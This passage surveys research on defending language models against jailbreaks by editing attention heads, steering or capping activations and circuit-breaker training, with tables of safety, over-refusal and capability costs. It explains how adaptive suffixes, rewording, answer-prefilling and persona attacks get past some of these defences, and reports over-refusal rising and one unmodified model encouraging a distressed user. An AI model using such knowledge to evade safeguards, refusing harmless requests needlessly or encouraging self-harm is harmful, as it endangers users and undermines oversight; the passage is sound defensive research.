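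The better test is to attack the edited model directly. Chu and colleagues generated new suffixes for each edited model, and the average safety rate was 70.7 per cent, compared with 43.2 per cent for the original models. (The paper gives 69.7, apparently because one of its tables has 89 per cent for Qwen3 and another has 83.) With the old suffixes, the edited models had averaged 89.5 per cent over five runs, compared with 46.5 for the originals. Adapting the attack therefore removed more than a third of the improvement. Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 95 per cent with the old suffixes to 62 with the new ones, and Guanaco-7B fell from 54 to 18.

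A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, also found an improvement under the new attacks, from an average of 46.2 to 68.2 per cent. One human annotator rated 100 responses without knowing which model had written them, and judged 68 per cent of the original models' responses safe and 94 per cent of the edited models'. The annotator's instructions counted incoherent and off-topic answers as safe, so the rating doesn't show whether the edited models still wrote well.

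The edit was less effective against an attack in which another model keeps rewording the request. The average safety rate rose from 39 to 57 per cent, with the largest gains in Qwen3 (from 48 to 94) and Mistral (from 2 to 34). Guanaco's rate rose only from 0 to 6 and Qwen2.5's from 4 to 20. This may be because rewording can hide the harm from the detection heads, which would leave little signal to amplify.

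Chu and colleagues also compared the edit with steering in three models. Steering, which added the refusal direction to the residual stream, gave an average safety rate of 83 per cent, and the edit gave 98 per cent. But these attacks weren't adapted to either defence, and the comparison covers only one version of steering.

### What stronger refusal costs

Chu and colleagues describe the loss of ability as small, with accuracy falling by 1.7 points across four multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and everyday reasoning, but the average fall in their table is 2.0 points. The table below shows each model's average accuracy on these benchmarks and how many harmless but risky-sounding prompts it refused.

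| Model | Safety rate, adapted attack (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 77 → 98 | 38.8 → 45.3 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 10.1 → 10.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 53 → 87 | 69.4 → 64.2 | 63.6 → 60.8 | 11.6 → 18.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 → 62 | 31.6 → 48.3 | 71.7 → 69.8 | 9.9 → 10.9 |
| Guanaco-7B | 10 → 18 | 19.7 → 26.2 | 61.3 → 61.1 | 10.5 → 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30 → 70 | 18.8 → 28.0 | 72.7 → 68.5 | 9.4 → 13.0 |
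| Qwen3-4B | 53 → 89 | 26.1 → 35.9 | 67.4 → 65.8 | 13.1 → 15.9 |
| Average | 43.2 → 70.7 | 34.1 → 41.3 | 67.9 → 65.8 | 10.8 → 13.5 |

The average fall of two points is small, but some losses were larger. Qwen2.5 lost 7.7 points on a test of physical common sense and 5.4 on a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, every model except Guanaco lost between 2.8 and 3.7 points. Guanaco's score had little room to fall, because it started at 34 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

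Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better. For a text of $N$ tokens to which the model assigns probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

LLaMA-2's perplexity rose from 11.6 to 18.4, which means that the typical probability it gave the correct next token fell from about 8.6 to 5.4 per cent. This is a serious loss, and multiple-choice tests can miss it because the model only has to rank a few given answers. Qwen2.5's perplexity rose by 38 per cent, but LLaMA-3's by only 8 per cent.

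Over-refusal increased in five of the six models. In Mistral, it rose by 16.7 points, while the rate of safe responses to attacks rose by about 26 points. Ordinary users would probably see a smaller increase in refusals, because the test prompts are meant to sound dangerous. But in most products, attacks are much rarer than harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

LLaMA-2's refusal rate on harmless prompts instead fell by 5.2 percentage points. Chu and colleagues suggest that the edit sharpened the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests. That is possible, but LLaMA-2's language modelling also worsened the most, and the test counts refusal phrases. A damaged model might produce fewer of these phrases without being more helpful. The phrase list printed in the paper also includes "However" and "Instead", which are common in helpful answers, so the absolute refusal rates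 are probably too high if the over-refusal test used this list.

Phrase counts and Llama Guard scores can change in opposite directions. On a second collection of plain harmful requests, the full edit raised the share of Guanaco's answers containing a refusal phrase from 39 to 82 per cent, but lowered Llama Guard's safety rate from 63 to 38 per cent. Either the edited model was writing refusal phrases in answers that were still harmful, or one of the measurements is wrong.

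The claim that the side effects are small is therefore fair for LLaMA-3. Its safety score rose 21 points, while accuracy fell 1.5 points, perplexity rose slightly and over-refusal rose 6.5 points. The claim understates the side effects for LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and Mistral's over-refusal would be a problem in most products.

### More scaling isn't safer

The results also depend on keeping the multiplier within a narrow range. Chu and colleagues tried larger multipliers on the same 3 per cent of detection and refusal heads, without changing the neurons. Against the suffix attack, doubling both groups gave an average safety rate of 74.0 per cent, tripling them gave 39.2 and quadrupling them gave 5.3, compared with 42.2 for the unmodified models.

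They don't explain this collapse. Broken text would usually count as safe, so the low rates suggest the models were producing harmful content, unless Llama Guard was flagging garbled answers that repeated words from the request. Some of the signal passes through a detection head and then a refusal head, so quadrupling both could multiply that part by as much as 16 before the model rescales the stream. Later layers never received inputs like that in training.

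Changing more heads can lower a model's general ability even when its safety rate holds steady. Doubling 5 per cent of the heads instead of 3 per cent kept Qwen3's safety rate against the suffix attack at 93 per cent, but lowered its MMLU score from 72.6 to 55.1. The best strength also varies between models, and Guanaco did better with tripling (59 per cent) than with doubling (28 per cent). A developer would have to tune the strength for each model and test general ability alongside safety.

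### Removing heads that suppress refusal

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives them more room to recognise a harmful request but also to produce reasons to comply with it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that several of these models had a strong refusal signal during most of their thinking, then lost it at the fixed markers that close the thinking, just before the answer. Well-aligned reasoning models showed little or no drop there, and in some the signal rose.

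The researchers had trained a linear probe on the last layer to predict from a single token's activation whether the model would refuse. To find which heads caused the fall, they took each head's output at the closing markers, set the other heads in its layer to zero, and applied the probe to what remained:

$$s = w \cdot \left(W^O z\right) + b$$

The offset $b$ is the same for every head, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose $b$ is 0.1 and $w \cdot (W^O z)$ is 0.5 for one head and −0.9 for another. The scores are 0.6 and −0.8, so the second head lowers the refusal signal. Most heads had little effect, but a few, mainly in the deeper layers, strongly lowered the signal. The paper calls these refusal suppression heads.

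Removing 3 per cent of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10 per cent in poorly aligned models. For comparison, two widely used models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, originally gave harmful answers to 31 and 32 per cent of the direct harmful requests in one benchmark. Removing 10 per cent more than doubled the probe's refusal score, but the researchers didn't generate answers at that level because removing that many heads can make the output collapse. After removing heads, they rescaled the output to keep its size stable.

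The probe's readings are harder to interpret than the drop in harmful answers. The probe was trained only on refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, so it may partly be detecting harm. It was also trained only on the final token after the thinking, but the researchers applied it to every earlier token. A high score in the middle of the thinking may therefore mean that the model represents the request as harmful, not that it is about to refuse.

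Another experiment supports the idea that the failure happens late in the process. When the researchers cut the thinking short and made the model answer at once, the signal fell less and the model refused more often. The closing markers are the same for harmful and harmless requests, so attention heads must be lowering the signal by bringing in information from the earlier text.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* does not recommend removing heads as a practical defence. It warns that one activation can carry information for several tasks, that other components may compensate for a missing head, and that existing software doesn't support changes of this kind. It gives no benchmark accuracy for the models with heads removed. It counts harmful answers only after complete removal, so it is unknown whether weakening the heads would be enough.

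The researchers instead fine-tuned the two DeepSeek models on the 700 examples, out of about 40,000, in which the refusal signal dropped most. The share of harmful answers to direct requests fell to 5.0 per cent in the larger model and 3.0 per cent in the smaller one, and scores on a hard knowledge test fell by a point or less. A developer who can retrain the model would probably prefer this fine-tuning to removing heads, because its side effects are at least partly known.

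### Reversing heads that write toxic words

Toxicity in this research means insulting or offensive language, which is easier to trace to particular words than dangerous instructions are. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, used this to choose heads in Mistral-7B. Every word in a model's vocabulary has a vector that the last layer uses to score it. The researchers collected a head's outputs over many texts into a matrix $H$ and approximated it with the vectors of toxic words only:

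$$H \approx W D$$

The rows of $D$ are the word vectors, and $W$ contains the weight of each word for each text. The algorithm, a form of matching pursuit, starts with the word whose vector best matches the head's outputs. It then adds the word that best matches what remains unexplained, recalculates all the weights and repeats, typically for 50 rounds. A head scores highly if toxic words explain a large share of the variation in its output.

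Basile and colleagues then reversed the sign of the highest-scoring heads and counted toxic responses with a separate classifier. As a control, they reversed ten random sets of other heads, with the same number in each layer. The figures below are the number of toxic responses divided by the unmodified model's number, on two sets of prompts designed to provoke such responses. The figures for the random sets are medians.

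| Heads reversed | Web prompts, chosen heads | Web prompts, random heads | Written test prompts, chosen heads | Written test prompts, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 32 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

Reversing random heads in the same layers barely reduced toxicity and sometimes increased it, which is good evidence that the choice of heads matters. With 32 of the chosen heads reversed, toxic words that were not used to choose them also appeared 28 per cent less often on the web prompts and 44 per cent less often on the written ones.

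The method is weaker as a defence, because between half and two-thirds of the toxic responses remained even with 32 heads reversed. There is also no measure of the text's fluency after the change. The method also needs a list of words that mark the unwanted output. Instructions for making a weapon can be polite and use ordinary technical vocabulary, so such a list might identify few useful heads.

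Basile and colleagues' experiments on image captions give some idea of the side effects. Reversing 16 heads linked to colour cut the number of colour words in a vision-language model's captions by 82 per cent, while a standard score for caption quality fell by 9 per cent. Multiplying the output of 32 such heads by five made colour words about 2.4 times as common and lowered the quality score by 11 per cent. That model tolerated much stronger scaling than the chat models Chu and colleagues tested, perhaps because short captions are easier to write or because colour heads affect the rest of the output less. In two other vision-language models, changing too many heads could disrupt the output. Basile and colleagues tested amplification only on captions, so their work doesn't show that it can make a model safer.

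### Training where heads look

A developer can also retrain heads so that an attack no longer changes what they attend to. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) does this with pairs of prompts, a plain request and the same request wrapped in misleading text. For every head and every shared token, the training penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of attention weights. This penalty is zero when the two sets are identical. If a head divides its attention 80 to 20 between two tokens in the plain prompt and 40 to 60 in the wrapped one, the penalty is about 0.09.

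Of the four training methods compared, this method improved resistance to jailbreaks the most on average across five models, although its lead over a method that matches the residual stream was within the margin of error. It had almost no effect on attacks that supply the opening words of the model's answer. Under these attacks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's extra compliance fell only from 52 to 46 per cent, and Gemma-3-27B's stayed at 36 per cent. Training on the model's output instead of its attention cut both figures to zero.

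The training fails against these attacks because words added after the prompt can't change any attention weight within it. The two sets of weights are therefore identical, so the penalty is zero and doesn't train the heads. Any defence that acts only on the prompt's tokens has the same weakness. Scaling a head's output avoids this because the scaling also applies to every token of the response.

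## Redirecting generation at the level of layers

If a defence changes only a few attention heads, the MLPs can restore the original behaviour, so other defences change the residual stream instead. The simplest method adds a refusal vector to the stream at one or more layers for every prompt. This makes models refuse most harmful requests and many harmless ones.

### Why constant steering causes over-refusal

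Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation's component along the refusal direction, its score, is above 1.0. A plain request for bomb instructions scores 1.6, but a jailbreak lowers the score to 0.2. A question about sharpening kitchen knives scores 0.3. To make the model refuse the jailbreak, a developer has to add more than 0.8, which also pushes the knife question above 1.0. A constant shift can't separate the two prompts, because it moves both by the same amount.

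Real models don't have such a sharp threshold, but successful jailbreaks tend to lower the refusal signal to about the level of harmless prompts. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024), a small Qwen model with a constant refusal vector declined to name two countries that use the euro.

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen et al., 2025) measured the damage in three chat models. A constant refusal vector made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct resist every jailbreak tested, but it also cut the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model answered from 92 to 4 per cent. Gemma-2-9B answered 6 per cent of these prompts and solved none of the problems in two mathematics tests. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 72 per cent of the XSTest prompts, but its score on the GSM8K mathematics test fell from 96 to 1, so the damage isn't limited to prompts that sound risky.

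### A gate in front of the refusal vector

Lee and colleagues' method, conditional activation steering (CAST), uses two vectors. A condition vector $c$ detects a kind of prompt, and a separate refusal vector $v$ changes the response:

$$h' = h + f(s)\,\alpha v, \qquad s = \cos\left(h,\ \frac{c \cdot h}{c \cdot c}\,c\right)$$

The fraction projects the activation $h$ onto $c$, so $s$ measures how closely $h$ lines up with the condition vector. The gate $f(s)$ is 1 if $s$ is above a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise.

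For example, let $c = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, $\theta = 0.5$ and $\alpha v = (1, 0, -2)$. The activation $(2, 1, 2)$ has length 3 and a dot product of 2 with $c$, so $s$ is about 0.67. This is above $\theta$, so the gate opens and the activation becomes $(3, 1, 0)$. The activation $(2, -1, 2)$ also has length 3, but its dot product with $c$ is 0.4, so $s$ is about 0.13 and the gate stays closed, leaving the activation unchanged.

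In this formula $s$ is never negative, because the projection of $h$ always points to the same side as $h$. An activation that points strongly away from $c$ would therefore open the gate too. In practice, Lee and colleagues pass the projection through a squashing function first. The gate can also be set to open when the similarity is below the threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model built on Llama 3, it opened when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. An automatic search picks the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that best separate the training prompts. Once the gate opens, the software adds the refusal vector at every later step.

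To build the condition vector, the researchers paired 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with random harmless instructions from the Alpaca collection. They averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens and took the direction along which these averages varied most. For the refusal vector, they used 100 ordinary instructions followed by typical openings of refusals or helpful answers.

They tested seven models on 450 new harmful requests and 500 new Alpaca instructions. The table gives the refusal rates for three of them:

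| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 → 90.7 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 → 86.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 → 83.3 | 1.0 → 2.4 |

For comparison, the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 76.2 per cent of the harmful requests and 2.0 per cent of the harmless ones.

Developers can also combine gates, for example by adding the refusal vector if the prompt is about hate speech or legal advice. They can reverse the comparison so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. Such restrictions worked better for subjects with a distinctive vocabulary. A model restricted to hate speech refused other prompts more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions, because legal questions resemble more of the other categories.

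The gate is a monitor and shares the weaknesses of other monitors. The harmless prompts used to test it came from the same collection as those used to train it, so its low false-alarm rates are weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar text. When Sheng and colleagues tested CAST, all three models scored zero on both mathematics tests. They think the gate misclassified the problems as malicious prompts. A threshold tuned on more varied harmless prompts might have prevented this, and CAST was a competitor to their own method. But probes trained on harmless text from a single source have failed in much the same way.

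The gate also missed some attacks. One widely shared jailbreak template failed against Qwen2.5-7B 25 per cent of the time both with and without CAST, probably because the gate never opened for those prompts.

### A transformation that is near zero on harmless prompts

AlphaSteer has no threshold. It multiplies the activation by a matrix $\Delta$ and adds the result, scaled by a strength $\lambda$:

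$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta h$$

The aim is for $\Delta h$ to be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector $r$ for malicious ones. To achieve the first part, Sheng and colleagues collect activations from many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix $H_b$. They then look for directions in which these activations have almost no component, which are the eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^\top$ with the smallest eigenvalues. If these eigenvectors are the columns of $\hat U$, the matrix

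$$P = \hat U \hat U^\top$$

keeps the part of an activation that lies in those directions and removes the rest. Harmless activations nearly vanish when multiplied by $P$.

The second step fits another matrix, $\tilde\Delta$, that turns what remains of the malicious activations $H_m$ into the refusal vector:

$$\min_{\tilde\Delta}\ \lVert \tilde\Delta P H_m - R \rVert + \beta\,\lVert \tilde\Delta P \rVert, \qquad \Delta = \tilde\Delta P$$

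Each column of $R$ is a copy of $r$, and the term with $\beta$ discourages overfitting.

Suppose harmless activations vary in their first two entries but always have a third entry of zero, while malicious ones have a third entry of about 3. Then $P$ keeps only the third entry, and $\Delta$ can multiply $r$ by one-third of its value. With $r = (1, 2, 0)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the harmless activation $(2, 1, 0)$ stays the same and the malicious activation $(2, 1, 3)$ becomes $(3, 3, 3)$. A gate would have to treat an unusual harmless prompt with a third entry of 0.3 as either harmless or malicious, but AlphaSteer shifts its activation by only $(0.1, 0.2, 0)$.

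Sheng and colleagues tested the method with seven kinds of jailbreak applied to 100 harmful questions, and GPT-4o judged the answers. In the table, the first number is the average safety rate and the second is an average utility score. The utility score combines the share of XSTest prompts answered with scores on a general instruction-following test and two mathematics tests.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
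|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 / 67.1 | 20.6 / 77.6 | 24.7 / 63.8 |
| Constant refusal vector | 100.0 / 29.1 | 100.0 / 19.7 | 99.4 / 2.4 |
| CAST | 80.6 / 30.2 | 67.3 / 30.1 | 73.0 / 25.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9 / 67.3 | 97.3 / 75.9 | 98.2 / 62.4 |

(The paper's average safety rates for Llama without steering, with CAST and with AlphaSteer are 1 to 3 points lower than its results for the individual attacks imply.)

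AlphaSteer kept most of the constant vector's protection and lost less than two points of utility in each model. On GSM8K, Llama's score went from 81 to 84, Qwen's from 96 to 95, and Gemma's stayed at 79. The lowest safety rate was 63 per cent, for Llama against requests written in code or cipher.

The mathematics protects only harmless prompts that resemble those in $H_b$. Even that protection is approximate, because a large and varied collection leaves no direction completely empty, so the researchers have to treat the smallest eigenvalues as zero. All seven attacks also predate AlphaSteer, so the results don't show how it would withstand prompts designed to avoid the directions it relies on.

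### Capping drift from the usual persona

The methods above push a model towards refusal. Activation capping instead keeps a model close to its usual persona, the helpful assistant its developers trained it to play. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues published the method in *The Assistant Axis* in January 2026.

Three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answered 240 questions as themselves and while playing each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a pirate or a ghost. The Assistant Axis is a model's average activation when it answers as itself minus its average across the roles. Harmful answers were more likely when a model's activations were further from the assistant end of the axis, though the correlation was moderate (between 0.39 and 0.52). Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant end, but models playing demons gave more harmful answers.

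Models also moved along the axis when nobody asked them to play a role. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Longer coding sessions may be less stable. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed 23 models through a session of 1,242 turns and found that drift was common but varied greatly between models. It measured drift by the style of the answers, not by activations.

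According to Anthropic's *assistant axis* page, constant steering towards the assistant end could also reduce jailbreaks but risks damaging the model's abilities. Capping therefore acts only when an activation falls too low on the axis. With $v$ as the axis, scaled to length one, and $\tau$ as the cap:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Let $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $\tau = 1.5$. The activation $(1, 0.5, 2)$ has a component of 1.0 along $v$, which is 0.5 below $\tau$. Capping adds $0.5v$ and gives $(1.3, 0.9, 2)$, whose component is exactly 1.5. An activation with a component of 2 does not change, because the cap is a minimum despite its name. Unlike CAST, capping adds only enough to reach that minimum, so a small drift leads to a small correction.

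Lu and colleagues set the cap at the 25th percentile of the components they had recorded, which was close to the average for normal answers. Capping a single layer had too little effect, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, at every token. On 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona, the caps reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and a few rose slightly.

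A 60 per cent reduction would still leave these jailbreaks succeeding roughly 26 to 35 per cent of the time, because they had succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time in the three unmodified models. The researchers also chose the layers and the cap using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, which may make the results look better than they would on new tests. They tested only attacks that work through a persona, and the cap might never activate when a model gives dangerous instructions while still sounding like an assistant.

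A cap also depends on the text used to set it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that caps set on English text do not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal answers in another language fall below the English cap, capping changes those answers, which brings back the problem of constant steering.

### Training a model to break off

Circuit breakers change the model permanently through training. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called representation rerouting, which trains the model so that activations that would normally produce harmful text no longer do so. Despite the name "circuit breakers", the method doesn't require identifying a circuit of heads and neurons.

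The training compares the original model's activations, $h^{\text{orig}}$, with those of the model being trained, $h^{\text{new}}$. On harmful text, it penalises any remaining similarity. On harmless text, it penalises any change:

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\ \cos(h^{\text{orig}}, h^{\text{new}})\right), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \lVert h^{\text{orig}} - h^{\text{new}} \rVert_2$$

If a harmful activation was $(3, 4)$ and training moves it to $(4, -3)$, the two vectors are at right angles and the first loss is zero. If a harmless activation moves from $(1, 2)$ to $(1, 2.5)$, the second loss is 0.5. The total at step $t$ of $T$ is

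$$L = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right) L_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

so training starts with rerouting alone and ends with equal weight on both losses.

Zou and colleagues needed harmful examples that showed what happens when refusal fails, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refuses most harmful requests. They therefore removed the request from many examples and kept only the harmful answer. They also included ordinary refusals among the examples on which the model's behavior should stay the same, so that it wouldn't lose its ability to refuse.

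Rerouting cut the average attack success rate across ten settings, nine of them attacks, from 76.7 to 9.8 per cent in Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent in Llama-3-8B. MT-Bench scores fell slightly, from 7.60 to 7.53 out of ten for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama. Attacks that supply the opening words of the answer, which had defeated training on attention weights, succeeded against Llama 3.3 per cent of the time, down from 84.9. Rerouting works against these attacks because it depends on the text the model is producing, not on how the prompt led to it.

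The protection was strongest for the kinds of harm in the training data. For example, training on cybercrime alone protected less well against other harms than training on a broad category of illegal activities did.

### Rerouting compared with a probe that halts

Zou and colleagues also used the same training data to build a conventional monitor from probes trained on the activations of each response token. The monitor replaced the response with a refusal if the probe score for any token crossed the threshold. They set the thresholds so that the probes refused about as many ordinary WildChat conversations as the rerouted models did. The attack success rates below are averages over five settings.

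| Method | Mistral, WildChat refused (%) | Mistral, attack success (%) | Llama-3, WildChat refused (%) | Llama-3, attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 | 80.6 | 2.2 | 32.6 |
| Linear probe | 3.6 | 19.0 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Small neural network as probe | 3.6 | 14.3 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Rerouting | 3.4 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

Rerouting did better on average, but the neural network probe beat it in two of the five settings for Mistral. The comparison favours the probes because the attackers did not know about them or try to evade them. But it also understates what probes can do, since each one read a single layer, unlike Anthropic's later probe.

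The table also shows a cost that MT-Bench misses. Rerouting nearly tripled Llama's refusals in ordinary conversations, from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent.

A later test by Sheng and colleagues suggests that circuit breakers can reduce a model's performance much more than the original paper reported. Safety rates were 84.4 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, 86.6 in Qwen2.5-7B and 70.1 in Gemma-2-9B, but GSM8K scores fell from 81 to 48 in Llama, from 96 to 17 in Qwen and from 79 to 73 in Gemma. Zou and colleagues used different models, and the outcome depends on which harmless examples the training protects, so poor tuning may explain part of the loss. Sheng and colleagues were also promoting another method. Still, a developer can't assume that losses in a new model will be as small as those in the original paper. Zou and colleagues claim robustness only for single-turn conversations.

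### What the user sees

Halting stops the response, and the software can show a notice explaining why, but the user keeps any text that has already appeared.

Steering towards refusal produces an ordinary refusal if it starts before the model begins its answer. For example, when asked to improve code for a fraudulent online shop, Llama-3.1-8B with AlphaSteer replied only that it couldn't help. If a gate turns on steering halfway through an answer, the model has already written part of it, and the result may be an awkward mixture of instructions and apology.

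Rerouting trains the model to move harmful activations away from their original direction without giving them a meaningful new one, so the text may become incoherent partway through a sentence. Zou and colleagues suggest using a probe to detect when this happens, then stopping the response and displaying a message. The change in activations should be easy to detect, because when they supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the retrained Llama's activations were already very different from the original model's by layer 10, before it had written anything of its own.

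Capped models often give a different answer instead of refusing. When told to play a broker of insider information, capped Qwen accepted the role but suggested legal alternatives or declined the harmful requests. This matters most for users who aren't attacking the model. In one simulated conversation, a distressed user grew attached to Llama and spoke of leaving the world behind, and the unmodified model encouraged them. With capping, it recognised the signs of serious distress and suggested that the user seek contact with other people. Halting generation would also have prevented the encouragement, but would have left the user with no reply.

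How a false alarm affects users also depends on the method. Users can recognise a halted answer or a refusal as a safety measure, but someone who gets nonsense in reply to a harmless question can't tell what went wrong. A cap applied by mistake would probably just make the answer sound a little more like a standard assistant.

### From detecting an error to correcting it

Reading a problem from a direction in the activations does not guarantee that pushing along that direction will fix it. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this on factual errors in *Detection Without Correction*. They asked 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, and trained probes to predict which answers would be wrong. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73, which is better than chance but weak. In the five largest models, the probability that the model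 gave to its own answer was a better predictor.

They then computed the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers and added it to the residual stream at one layer, just before the answer began. They tried six strengths, three in each direction. Steering did not correct any wrong answers in any of the seven models.

The result is good evidence against the simplest form of the assumption, but its scope is narrow. Roy and colleagues changed the activations at one position and one layer, while Lu and colleagues found that even capping needs several layers and applied it at every token. A result of exactly zero is also surprising, because a push strong enough to change many answers should occasionally produce a correct one by luck. Roy and colleagues report only the corrections, so steering may have hardly changed the answers at all. *Inference-Time Intervention*,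 which shifted the output of several heads throughout the answer, made a model more truthful.

Factual errors are also harder to fix than harmful answers. A model can correct a wrong date only if it has learned the right one, and steering it towards truth in general cannot supply that date. A refusal requires no such knowledge, and the same few words will do for almost any harmful request. Steering can therefore produce refusals even if it fails to correct factual errors.

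CAST avoids the assumption because it detects with one vector and steers with another. Developers building on a monitor can do the same and test the two vectors separately.

### Steering a model that reasons first

Steering is more complicated in reasoning models because the answer depends on the model's chain of thought as well as the prompt. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond a Single Direction*, using a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They steered the model away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it always refused, to test how robust its refusals were.

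Steering reversed only 39 per cent of the refusals when the model's original reasoning stayed in place, but 70 per cent when that reasoning was removed. The original reasoning typically gave ethical reasons to refuse, and the model could still read them while it wrote the answer, even though steering had changed its activations. When the model wrote new reasoning under steering, 94 per cent of the refusals were reversed. The new reasoning still reversed 48 per cent after steering was switched off, so the text alone accounted for about half of the effect.

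Refusal in this model therefore depends on both the activations and the written reasoning, and either can partly restore refusal when the other changes. Yang and colleagues tested only one model and did not check which parts of the reasoning mattered.

They also did not test steering towards refusal, which a defence would do, but it might meet the same resistance. If a model has already written several paragraphs in favour of complying, a gate that opens only at the final answer has to overcome that text. It would probably be better to monitor the reasoning from its first token and steer before the argument is complete. Steering then would also come before the late drop in the refusal signal that some of these models show.

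Experiments on this will need a reliable way to detect refusals. In 50 responses that Yang and colleagues labelled by hand, a search for stock phrases found 36 per cent of the refusals, while a version of Llama Guard found 84 per cent. Sheng and colleagues did not test AlphaSteer on reasoning models, and Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's thinking mode, so it is still unknown whether either method works while a model is reasoning.

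## Measuring what an intervention costs

Papers that propose changes to heads or layers usually report little loss of general ability, but their evidence is often an average score on a few multiple-choice tests, which is too narrow. An intervention causes capability loss if, on harmless requests, it makes the model less accurate or less fluent, makes it refuse more often, lowers the quality of its long answers, or unintentionally changes other behaviour, such as how readily the model expresses uncertainty.

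### What an average score leaves out

An average score can hide a loss of accuracy on one test. If a model loses 8 points on one of four tests and nothing on the others, its average falls by only 2. The tests may also not cover a skill that gets worse. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), which studies changes applied while a model runs, found little or no loss on MMLU and GSM8K, but lower pass rates for writing code and calling external tools.

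Multiple-choice tests can also miss a loss of fluency, as Chu and colleagues' edit of LLaMA-2 showed, so many researchers measure perplexity as well. However, *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) warns that repetitive text can have very low perplexity. A model that repeats one sentence, giving each token a probability of 0.9, has a perplexity of about 1.1 on its own output, while good prose whose tokens typically have a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. Measuring perplexity on existing text avoids this problem but doesn't test the model's own writing.

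A model also cannot refuse on a multiple-choice test if the software only compares the probabilities of the given answers. In *Constitutional adapters*, several interventions that barely affected MMLU scores raised refusals of harmless prompts by 10 to 18 points. Refusing can even raise some truthfulness scores, because an answer such as "I have no comment" is never false. *IDEEA* (2026) reports that steering Llama-2-7B towards truthfulness raised the share of true answers, but refusals rose to 31 per cent of all answers. The loss of informative answers showed up only in a score that combined truth with informativeness.

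Interventions degrade long answers more than short ones because errors accumulate. Suppose an intervention lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99.5 to 99 per cent. On a one-step question, the success rate falls by half a percentage point. On a 100-step task, if any error spoils the result and errors are independent, it falls from 61 to 37 per cent.

### How small a loss a test can detect

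Even for accuracy alone, most tests are too small to rule out a modest loss. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 70 per cent before and after an intervention, measured on two independent sets of 1,000 questions. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.0205$$

or about 2 points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is 4 points. The two scores are identical, but the intervention could still have cost the model 2 points, or even 4. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about 4,000 questions per run, and narrowing it to 1 point would take about 16,000.

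A paired comparison gets more from the same number of questions. Both versions of the model answer the same 1,000 questions, and the researcher counts the questions that only the original got right, $b$, and those that only the modified version got right, $c$. Questions that both versions get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. The estimated loss is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b + c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

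If $b$ is 40 and $c$ is 20, the loss is 2 points and the interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points, which is good evidence of a loss. With independent runs, the same 2-point difference would have an interval running from a 2-point gain to a 6-point loss.

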